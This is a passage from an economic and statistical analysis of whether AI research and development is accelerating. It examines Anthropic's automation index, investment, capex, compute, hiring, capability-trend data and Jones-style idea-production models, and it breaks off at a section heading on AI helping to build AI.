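Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal work records, including staff messages on Slack. A model could misjudge how much direction a person gave, particularly if they gave it in an unrecorded conversation. In that case the index would put too much of the work at AL4.

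The dividing line between AL3 and AL4 can make gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose Claude needed detailed directions for a quarter of all tasks in February, and by August could just barely do them from a short instruction. Those tasks would move from AL3 to AL4, and the share of work that Claude leads would rise by 25 percentage points, even if the staff saved only a few minutes on each task.

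AI's share of the work can also rise without agents replacing any human labour. If people lead 74 projects and agents start another 26 that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 26% of the total, and the employees are as busy as before. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measures of the fraction of work done by AI because having AI changes which work a company does. The extra projects may still be useful, but they are presumably worth less on average than the ones people had already chosen.

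Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure shows that researchers delegate much more to Claude than they did in February. But the index measures who leads the work, not how fast it gets done, so the claim about speed is an inference.

Anthropic's count of agents is even harder to interpret. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. If that was the average around the clock, they ran for 720,000 hours a day, or 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. That is about 17 agent-workdays for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, compared with 3.1 at OpenAI. Anthropic's ratio would be higher if it included only research staff.

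Anthropic may use agents more heavily, but the companies may also count running agents differently, for example by including or excluding one that is waiting for an experiment to finish. Without a shared definition, the gap between the two ratios could reflect differences in the companies' software more than in their research labour.

Measures of code have similar problems. Anthropic says in its prospectus that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If people wrote the remaining 10% themselves, the average engineer would still be writing 4.5 times as much code by hand each day as the average engineer's total daily contribution in 2024.

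That is hard to believe. The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things, and that Claude's contributions are much longer than people's. In any case, agents can easily produce long programs, and a longer program isn't necessarily better.

### Checking the companies' figures

All these measures of agent use come from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish. Anthropic had an obvious reason to look productive when it was preparing to sell shares. METR (2026) cautions that it is difficult to judge the size of AI's contributions relative to human effort, and that reports favour successes. Publishing methods, as OpenAI did in an appendix, makes some of these problems easier to spot, but outsiders still can't repeat the measurements without the underlying records.

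Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to internal systems and data, and to have them monitor metrics such as its automation index. Evaluators could check whether a sample of the tasks rated AL4 needed as little human direction as the rating implies. They could also compare how researchers spend their time before and after adopting agents, to help estimate the value of an agent-workday.

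METR has already carried out a study of this kind at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might limit further acceleration.

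## Are investment and hiring accelerating, or only growing?

Corporate investment in AI grew by an average of 36% a year between 2013 and 2025, but its growth did not accelerate over the period as a whole. Acceleration here means a rise in g, the logarithmic growth rate. Growth averaged 39% a year in the first six years and 33% in the last six. The yearly rates, calculated from Stanford HAI's totals, vary greatly.

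| Year | Growth | g |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 31% | 0.27 |
| 2015 | 34% | 0.29 |
| 2016 | 33% | 0.29 |
| 2017 | 59% | 0.46 |
| 2018 | 48% | 0.39 |
| 2019 | 30% | 0.26 |
| 2020 | 115% | 0.76 |
| 2021 | 63% | 0.49 |
| 2022 | −30% | −0.35 |
| 2023 | −21% | −0.23 |
| 2024 | 26% | 0.23 |
| 2025 | 130% | 0.83 |

The eight values of g for 2014 to 2021 add up to 3.21, an average of 0.40 a year, or annual growth of 49%. Investment then fell by 25% a year for two years before it recovered.

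The growth rate, g, has risen every year since 2022, which is by definition acceleration. But part of that rise reflects a slowing decline followed by a recovery. The 2025 total was 61% above the 2021 peak, an average increase of 13% a year over four years, far below the 49% a year before the peak.

### The choice of start year

A simple test for acceleration is to cut a period in half and compare the average growth in each half. The result for corporate investment depends on where the period starts:

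| Period | Yearly growth, first half | Yearly growth, second half | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2025 | 39% | 33% | Slightly slower |
| 2015–2025 | 54% | 21% | Much slower |
| 2017–2025 | 61% | 13% | Much slower |
| 2019–2025 | 35% | 32% | About the same |
| 2021–2025 | −25% | 70% | Much faster |

Only the period that starts at the 2021 peak shows acceleration, because the whole fall is in its first half and the whole recovery is in its second. It is reasonable to look at recent years separately, since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and may have changed how investors behave. But 2022 and 2023 were unusually weak, so almost any recovery from them would look like acceleration.

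Private investment, the better measure of money reaching AI companies, has the same problem. Its growth fell from 54% a year between 2017 and 2021 to 24% a year between 2021 and 2025, but within the second period its yearly growth rose from −22% in 2022 to −8% in 2023, 45% in 2024 and 128% in 2025.

### Where the 2025 increase came from

If 2025 was a fluke, a few enormous deals would be the obvious cause. The average size of a deal and the number of deals both rose, however, and logarithms make it easy to compare their contributions:

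- Funding events of known size: 3,329 to 5,181, so ln(5,181/3,329) = 0.44
- Average size: $45.5 million to $66.5 million, so ln(66.5/45.5) = 0.38
- Total: 0.44 + 0.38 = 0.82, which is growth of 127.5%

The increase in the number of deals accounts for 54% of the growth in investment, and larger deals account for the other 46%. Deals became more common in every size class. Stanford HAI counts 51% more deals below $50 million, 96% more between $100 million and $500 million, and 87% more above $1 billion. Better disclosure doesn't explain the increase, because the share of deals with no published amount was 5.9% in both years.

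Stanford HAI doesn't give a total for the 28 rounds above $1 billion, but six are easy to identify. OpenAI raised $40 billion, Anthropic $13 billion, Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor) $2.3 billion and Thinking Machines Lab $2 billion. BusinessLIVE's *AI boom drives global venture funding to new heights* (2025) also reports $5.3 billion for xAI and $2 billion for the French developer Mistral AI. Without these six, private investment in 2025 would have been $280 billion, still 85% above the full total for 2024.

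The other 22 rounds would have to average $5.8 billion each to bring the rest of the market down to the 2024 total, which is unlikely. In the third quarter of 2025, for example, only two venture rounds worldwide were larger than $2 billion, although Quid also counts debt and private equity deals. The 2025 increase was broad rather than a spike at one company, but it is still only one year of growth.

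Growth in 2026 has been much narrower. AI companies raised $495.5 billion in the first nine months, 2.8 times as much as a year earlier, in 21% fewer deals, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights reported in Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026). The average deal must have grown about 3.6-fold. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $227 billion. The other companies raised $268.5 billion, which was still about 50% more than all AI companies had raised in the same months of 2025.

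Venture capital investment, in which AI is the largest theme, surged in early 2026 because of a few very large rounds. Business Standard's *Global VC hits all time high* reports that KPMG's total for all venture capital rose from $128.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $330.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Ten rounds supplied more than $206 billion of that. The rest raised less than $125 billion, which was below the previous quarter's total. By the third quarter, the total had fallen to $170.9 billion, according to Newmoney's *KPMG*.

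After that spike, investment fell back, but to a higher level than before. Crunchbase's count for the third quarter was the lowest of 2026 but still 53% above the same quarter of 2025. National Law Review's *Q3 2026* reports that about a third of the money went to 27 companies.

### Capital expenditure

Acceleration is much clearer in capex than in venture funding, and it began in 2024. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts spending by *hyperscalers*, the companies with the largest data centres, at $97 billion in 2020, $154 billion in 2023 and $416 billion in 2025. That spending grew by 17% a year from 2020 to 2023 and by 64% a year from 2023 to 2025.

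It is harder to say whether growth has continued to speed up since then. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* fits a steady growth rate of 70% a year to the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (September 2025) also found steady growth, with capital spending up 72% in the latest quarter and 72% over the latest four quarters. If growth had been accelerating, the rate for the latest quarter should have been higher than the rate for the four quarters.

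Vanguard's figure for 2026 is $777 billion, which includes forecasts because the year isn't over. That is 87% above its 2025 figure of $416 billion, and Vanguard describes the series as showing "a dramatic acceleration". Epoch AI reached almost the same amount for 2026, $770 billion, by extending its trend of 70% annual growth. But that trend implies about $450 billion for 2025, 8% more than Vanguard's figure, and this difference is enough to change the result from steady growth to acceleration. The 2025 figures probably differ because the two counts include different companies or leases.

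Reported spending by the four largest companies supports some acceleration this year. Their total grew by about 64% in 2025, and their latest guidance implies growth of 76–80% for 2026. Capex in the first nine months was $496.7 billion, 93% higher than a year earlier, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. For the third quarter, Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives $207 billion against $113 billion a year earlier, an increase of 83%. The Financial Times forecast implies a nine-month total of about $508 billion, so the two counts don't use the same definition, and comparing their growth rates can't show whether growth slowed during the year.

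### Compute

The compute bills of frontier AI companies grow faster than capex, but less regularly. Anthropic's bill grew 5.8-fold in 2024 and 2.7-fold in 2025, and will grow about 4.2-fold in 2026 if the fourth quarter matches the third. Epoch AI summarises this as fourfold annual growth, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's bill grew 2.8-fold in 2025, from the $5.8 billion that Stanford HAI shows for 2024, and will grow 3.1-fold in 2026 if the company spends the $50 billion it plans to. (An estimate of $6.8 billion for 2024 would fit poorly with reports, cited by Epoch AI, that Anthropic's bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's that year.) OpenAI's spending therefore seems to be accelerating slightly, but the evidence is only two growth rates, one of them based on a plan.

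By contrast, growth in additions to the world's supply of AI computing power has slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Much of the 2023 growth came from a new chip, Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s and closely related H200s in the last quarter of 2022, 422,000 a year later and 681,000 a year after that. Quarterly sales of these chips grew 13-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second.

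There are hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

The new supply of AI computing power has been growing more slowly since 2023, but comparing growth rates with different start years could make it look as if growth had recently sped up. The total computing power of all AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Epoch AI's series for Nvidia chips alone has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

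### Job postings and staff

The share of American job postings that list an AI skill grew by an average of about 11% a year from 2015 to 2024, then by 55% in 2025. This acceleration comes entirely from one year, and looser use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" may explain part of it. The number of AI postings that ask for Python rose by almost 30% in 2025, so AI postings for people who write code probably grew much more slowly than 55%.

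Anthropic's headcount growth could be accelerating or slowing, depending on how many employees it had in September 2025, which nobody outside the company knows exactly. It had 940 employees in late 2024, somewhere from 1,800 to 2,200 in September 2025, and 5,300 in September 2026. The yearly growth factor rose from 2.4 to 2.9 if the September 2025 figure was 1,800, but fell from 3.1 to 2.4 if it was 2,200.

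OpenAI's headcount has grown faster since late 2023 than its average rate over the company's whole history, whichever source's headcount figures are correct. In the table below, a yearly multiple of 1.39 means growth of 39% a year.

| Series | Earlier yearly multiple | Later yearly multiple | Result | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate investment | 1.39 (2013–2019) | 1.33 (2019–2025) | Roughly steady | Low: depends on the start year |
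| Private investment since the 2021 peak | 0.85 (2021–2023) | 1.82 (2023–2025) | Accelerating | High that growth rose, low that it will last |
| Hyperscaler capex | 1.17 (2020–2023) | 1.64 (2023–2025) | Accelerated in 2024 | High |
| Capex of the four largest companies | 1.64 (2025) | 1.76–1.80 (2026 guidance) | Slightly accelerating | Low: prices also rose |
| OpenAI compute spending | 2.8 (2025) | 3.1 (2026 plan) | Slightly accelerating | Low |
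| Anthropic compute spending | 5.8, then 2.7 (2024, 2025) | about 4.2 (2026) | No clear change | Low |
| New AI computing capacity | about 6 (2023) | 2.5 (since 2024) | Slowed after 2023 | Fairly high |
| AI share of US job postings | 1.11 (2015–2024) | 1.55 (2025) | One fast year | Low |
| Anthropic headcount | 2.4–3.1 (to September 2025) | 2.4–2.9 (to September 2026) | Could be steady | Low |
| OpenAI headcount | 1.7–2.0 (2015–2025) | 2.4 to over 3 (late 2023 to autumn 2025) | Accelerating | Moderate |

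Every input has grown quickly over its full period, but they haven't all accelerated at the same time. Evidence of acceleration is strongest for spending on data centres, while evidence of a slowdown is strongest for growth in the computing power bought with that spending.

### Adjusting for prices

General inflation hardly affects whether investment appears to be accelerating. Assuming prices rose by 3% a year, corporate investment has grown by 32% a year since 2013 instead of 36%. Steady inflation lowers every year's growth by about the same amount, so only a huge change in the inflation rate could create or hide acceleration. Adjusted for inflation of 8% in 2022 and 3% in 2025, roughly the American figures, corporate investment changed by −35% in 2022 and +123% in 2025, the same pattern as in the unadjusted figures.

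The prices of what AI companies buy matter much more, and the price of compute matters most. Epoch AI's breakdown puts compute at about 70% of Anthropic's 2025 expenses. A 30% rise in the price of compute would therefore raise Anthropic's costs by about 21%, while a 30% rise in pay would raise them by at most about 9%, because salaries are only part of the remaining expenses.

Higher pay can still raise spending on researchers without increasing their number. Meta, for instance, offered very large pay packages to top AI researchers in 2025. Headcounts avoid this problem because they measure people rather than money, but they miss any improvement in research labour if higher pay attracts better researchers.

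AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so the price of a given amount of computing has fallen by about 23% a year (1 − 1/1.3). But the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, as demand from frontier developers exceeded supply. Both can happen at once because buyers can get more computing per dollar from new chips while a shortage raises the rent on existing ones.

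Even if OpenAI's spending is accelerating slightly, its compute is probably growing no faster than before, and possibly more slowly. Its computing capacity grew a little over fourfold in 2025, from the equivalent of about 400,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million. It plans to spend 3.1 times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Its compute would grow about fourfold if each dollar bought 30% more computing, but only about 2.4-fold if chip-hours cost 30% more. The true figure should be closer to fourfold if OpenAI signed most of its contracts before rents rose, and Epoch AI expects roughly fourfold growth.

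Higher prices could also explain the apparent acceleration in capex. Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* reports that a shortage has sharply raised memory-chip prices, and that fibre-optic cable and electric power are also scarce. The four largest companies' capex would have to grow by about 78% in 2026, compared with 64% in 2025. If data centres cost 8–9% more to build and equip than they would have if prices had changed at the same rate as in 2025, the quantity of equipment is growing no faster than in 2025 (1.78 ÷ 1.085 = 1.64).

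In 2025, newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold while capex grew 1.7-fold, so each dollar of capex bought about 59% more computing than in 2024. That is about twice the usual improvement of 30%. Companies may have spent a larger share of their budgets on AI chips, or moved to cheaper chips.

Epoch AI's chip data show how much the price of computing can fall between chip generations. An Nvidia A100 cost about $12,000 but had only 32% of an H100's computing power, so matching one $25,000 H100 took around $38,000 worth of A100s. Google's estimated cost for the same amount of computing fell from about $13,600 with its TPU v5e chips to $4,400 with the newer TPU v6e.

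An H100-equivalent is an imperfect unit because it measures peak calculation speed, and running AI agents also takes a lot of memory. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity of the world's chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold over one year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. The growth rate of compute as an input therefore depends on what developers want to use it for.

### Why a few years are not enough

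A formula for the change in the growth rate shows how much depends on a single year:

change in g = ln(X₃/X₂) − ln(X₂/X₁) = ln X₃ − 2 ln X₂ + ln X₁

The middle year's value affects both growth rates, so if it is unusually low, the formula shows a large acceleration even when the underlying trend is smooth. Suppose a series normally doubles every year, from 10 to 20 to 40, but a bad second year holds it at 15. If it still reaches 40 in the third year, the growth rates are 50% and 167% instead of 100% in both years.

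More years help only if growth doesn't vary too much. A straight line fitted to the twelve values of g for corporate investment is almost flat, falling by 0.004 a year. But the slope's standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved it, is 0.03, so with this few points the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to +0.06 a year. An increase of 0.06 a year would turn growth of 30% into growth of about 150% within eleven years. Twelve growth rates can't rule out an acceleration that large, or a similarly large slowdown. The test also treats the years as independent, which is generous, because a boom and the slump after it are clearly connected.

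Investment growth in 2025 was extreme by past standards, but so was the 115% growth in 2020. In early 2021, an analyst with seven growth rates might reasonably have concluded that a new era had begun. Investment grew by another 63% in 2021, then fell for two years. For private investment to keep accelerating in 2026, Quid's total would have to exceed $784 billion, which is 2.275 times the 2025 figure. Even that would not show that the new rate could last, since one or two companies might account for much of the increase.

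Shorter periods provide more data points but also more noise. Broadcom, which makes chips for Google, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth in a year, but the jump happened partly because Broadcom switched to a more powerful chip, which it can't do every quarter.

Rounding and revisions can also determine whether growth appears to accelerate when a series is short. OpenAI disclosed data-centre power of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which suggests growth by a factor of 3.0 in 2024 and 3.2 in 2025. But 0.2 could be rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25, so the factor for 2024 could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3, while the factor for 2025 was between 2.8 and 3.5.

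Crunchbase first counted $97 billion of venture funding for the third quarter of 2025. A year later it counted $104 billion for the same quarter, presumably because it had found more deals. Funding in the third quarter of 2026 was up 53% from the revised figure and 64% from the original one. The 2026 figure is also a first count, so if it later rises by the same proportion, 64% will be the better estimate.

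## Do more money and more people make AI improve faster?

Frontier AI companies have been doubling or tripling their staff every year, and their compute spending has grown even faster. This growth should bring rapid progress, but progress may not keep accelerating, because discoveries usually get harder to make as a field advances. Research effort may have to keep growing just to maintain the pace.

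### How effort turns into progress

Economists describe this with an equation that goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply the model to AI. One common way to write it is:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI, it can stand for *algorithmic efficiency*: if developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability, A has doubled.
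- L is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the units.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is below 1, they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, they don't. If it is 1, the same team makes A grow half as fast once A has doubled.

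More effort raises the growth rate, but the resulting progress lowers it again. Taking logarithms of both sides and looking at how they change over time gives:

change in ln(growth rate of A) = λ × growth rate of L − β × growth rate of A

Suppose effort grows at a constant rate. If A grows too fast, the right-hand side is negative and progress slows. If A grows too slowly, progress picks up. It settles where the two terms cancel out:

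growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

Only the growth rate of the research effort appears in this result, not its size. A company that suddenly increases its research staff tenfold, then goes back to growing it at the old rate, will improve its technology faster for a while. Eventually it returns to the old pace of improvement, though with better technology than it would otherwise have had.

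In this example, λ = β = 1, and effort and technology both double every year until the growth rate of effort changes. The table shows the factor by which A grows in each year after the change.

| Effort each year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 1.69 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Grows 1.5x | 1.85 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.57 | 1.54 | 1.5 |
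| Doubles | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Triples | 2.26 | 2.67 | 2.88 | 2.96 | 2.99 | 3 |

Effort has to double every year to keep AI progress steady. If it grows by only half each year, progress slows down, even though that growth would be extraordinary in most industries. If effort starts to triple each year instead, progress accelerates for about three years and then holds steady at the faster pace. For progress to keep accelerating, the growth rate of effort would have to keep rising.

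A smaller β makes progress faster, but growth is still steady. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, A quadruples every year if effort doubles every year. Steady growth in effort produces lasting acceleration only if β is zero or negative, meaning that ideas aren't getting harder to find.

### The evidence from computer chips

The best-known evidence that ideas do get harder to find comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treated growth as the product of two things, the effective number of researchers and research productivity, so that:

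research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ effective number of researchers

They calculated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that a pay rise doesn't count as more research. They then applied the method to various industries, products and firms.

Bloom and colleagues found research productivity falling everywhere they looked. Their most striking example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Since the growth rate stayed roughly the same, research productivity fell by about 94%.

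Over a little more than four decades, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. That is a ratio λ/β of roughly 5, so extra effort produced large gains in chip density, although it didn't make chips improve at a faster rate.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether this decline should be measured against constant percentage growth. If progress means the number of components added to a chip, a modern researcher achieves far more than one in the 1970s, since 21 doublings are a two-million-fold increase. The objection is fair, but this report defines acceleration in terms of growth rates, so percentages suit the question.

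*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the main recent challenge to the view that ideas are getting harder to find. It follows the patents of all American firms over 45 years and examines separately how research leads to ideas and how ideas lead to growth. Patents per unit of research input rose. Firms that patented more still grew more productive, but firms' average growth, after accounting for patents, declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* makes a similar argument, suggesting that ideas might just be harder to sell.

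This is a serious objection to using the economy-wide slowdown as evidence about research. It is weaker against the result for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured chip density, which doesn't depend on sales. Patents also vary in importance, and a firm can file more of them without having better ideas. AI capabilities are more like chip density than a firm's productivity, so it is still reasonable to expect diminishing returns in AI.

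The essay *Draft for comment* argues that diminishing returns don't have to end in stagnation. In Jones's model, progress continues as long as effort grows.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that λ/β is about 1 for AI, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The worked example above is therefore close to their best guess. That guess is rough, because other estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 2.5-fold to tenfold, which would put the ratio anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1. The calculation also assumes steady progress.

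The NanoGPT speedrun is a small public project in which contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, and found little sign that the work needed for each gain had increased since January 2025.

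Taken at face value, this result implies a β close to zero, which surprised METR. But the estimate is based on two interviews and an AI model's judgement of how much work each improvement took. Contestants may also borrow ideas from research elsewhere, which takes little effort and would hide any increase in the difficulty of finding improvements.

### Has AI progress accelerated?

AI progress has clearly accelerated on the ECI, which has a roughly logarithmic scale. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*.

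The size of the change is less certain, because scores for older models are imprecise. In the data published with Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, GPT-4 scores 125.8, but its confidence interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7. That 18-point range equals more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. The interval for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is about 7 points wide.

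The earlier rate also depends on where the series begins. From Google's GLaM in December 2021 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the best score rose by 7.9 points a year. If the series starts with GPT-3.5, three months after GLaM, the rate is 4.2 points a year. The rate from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro was 16.6 points a year, which is about two or four times the earlier rate, depending on which model the series starts with.

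METR's time horizon also suggests that AI progress has sped up. METR's January 2026 estimates put the average doubling time at about 196 days since 2019, but 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure is probably a little too short, because METR corrected its method in March and lowered some recent values by up to 20%. Epoch AI looked for a single break in the time-horizon trend and found growth only 40% faster from October 2024. The time horizon is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than of how much it sped up.

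Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined the question more thoroughly. It covered the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

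Three of the four measures had accelerated. A pair of straight lines predicted them best, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as steeply.

Two straight lines describe progress that changes speed once and is otherwise steady. Some of the other curves describe progress that keeps getting faster, and several of them predicted individual measures almost as well as the two lines did. The data up to April 2026 therefore couldn't show whether the acceleration had ended.

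WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which isn't what developers have been training their models for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The same improvement in coding can raise both the ECI and the time horizon, so the three measures are not independent evidence of acceleration. Progress on work that is harder to check, such as writing a good legal argument, may not have accelerated as much.

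### Faster-growing inputs or new methods?

If money and people caused the acceleration of 2024, their growth should have jumped at about the same time or earlier. Cunningham and colleagues' figures allow a rough test. They estimate that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Multiplying compute by algorithmic efficiency gives *effective compute*, and the growth it needs is:

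yearly growth factor = e^(ECI points per year ÷ 6.5)

A gain of eight points a year requires effective compute to grow 3.4-fold annually, and a gain of fifteen requires tenfold growth. No known input's growth rate rose that sharply in early 2024. Training compute for notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff at the frontier companies two- to threefold. Growth in the supply of new AI computing power slowed after 2023. Capital expenditure began growing faster in 2024, but data centres take time to build, so most of that money came too late to affect models released that spring.

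One flaw in the test is that eight points a year implies effective compute grew more slowly than physical training compute alone, even though algorithms were improving. Either the early ECI scores are inaccurate or 6.5 points overstates the effect of compute. If the effect is smaller, inputs would have needed an even bigger jump to explain the change. A more important problem is that developers have published little about training compute since 2024.

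New methods seem to explain faster progress better than more money or people do. In November 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model, scored 129.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Four weeks later, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.3. At the earlier rate of progress, a gain of that size would have taken about a year and a half. OpenAI built both models with largely the same staff and data centres, so most of the difference probably comes from how it trained and ran them.

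The dates don't match perfectly. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the ECI's estimated break in April. But the release was close to the October break in the time horizon, and because the early scores are uncertain, the April estimate could easily be off by a few months.

Methods and inputs are also hard to separate. Developers trained reasoning models with much more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the successful ones. These models also use more compute for each answer than earlier models did. Reasoning was a new idea, but it also gave companies a new way to make models more capable by spending more money.

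The acceleration could be temporary. Popst, in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that developers have been scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it tenfold while its total training compute rises by only 9%. Once it takes half, another tenfold increase requires 5.5 times as much total compute. Progress would then depend much more on how fast total compute grows.

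Popst also argues that AI coding tools can't explain the change in 2024, because they didn't become useful to researchers until at least 18 months later. He bases this date on anecdotes, but it fits OpenAI's figures, which show that its researchers' use of agents grew enormously only in 2026.

### Can researchers stand in for compute?

So far, L has stood for all research effort, but AI research takes both people and compute for experiments, and the value of hiring depends on how well people can replace compute. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and need fewer of them. But they may still have to test their ideas on large models, and extra staff can't do much while they wait for chips.

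Economists express this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). Above 1, people and compute are substitutes, and a company can make up for a shortage of one with the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input holds back research. The table shows research effort when the amount of labour increases but compute stays the same, assuming that both inputs have equal weight:

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
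|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2x | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10x | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100x | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |

The value of σ makes little difference when a company doubles its staff, but it would matter a great deal if AI agents multiplied research labour a hundredfold, because with σ at 0.5 even unlimited labour would only double the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with data from 2014 to 2024. They assumed that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for a given amount of research. Their equation, slightly simplified, was:

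ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by using a lot more compute per employee, σ is high. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would make people and compute strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models. These models have grown, so the same amount of compute allows fewer such experiments. When they replaced research compute with the number of these experiments it could support, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also increases.

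The estimates conflict over whether compute and research staff are substitutes or complements because they depend on which price is used. A unit of compute became cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment at the frontier became more expensive. Meanwhile, companies spent a shrinking share of their research money on staff. Measured by the price of a unit of compute, this suggests substitution, because companies shifted spending toward compute as it became cheaper. Measured by the price of a frontier experiment, it suggests complementarity, because companies kept buying experiments even as they became more expensive.

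Neither estimate is strong. Both rely on only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Wages were partly guesswork, and headcounts included sales staff. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This especially weakens the estimate of −0.10, because it makes the number of frontier-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes.

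The 2.58 figure also has a problem. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of frontier models should have made little difference, but it changed the result completely. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

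Cost shares give a cruder estimate. If a company divides its budget sensibly, 1% more of an input raises research effort by roughly 1% times that input's share of spending. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a labour share of 70%, taken from American research spending in general. The share is much lower for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model. If researchers and compute were the only inputs, 10% more researchers would then add about 3% to research effort, and 10% more compute would add about 7%.

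Compute can also limit how much good ideas help. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others which found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have happened only because their employers kept building larger models. If compute stopped growing, part of that progress might stop too, though researchers might adapt by looking for methods that work better on small training runs, as academics with few chips already do.

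### When AI helps to build AI

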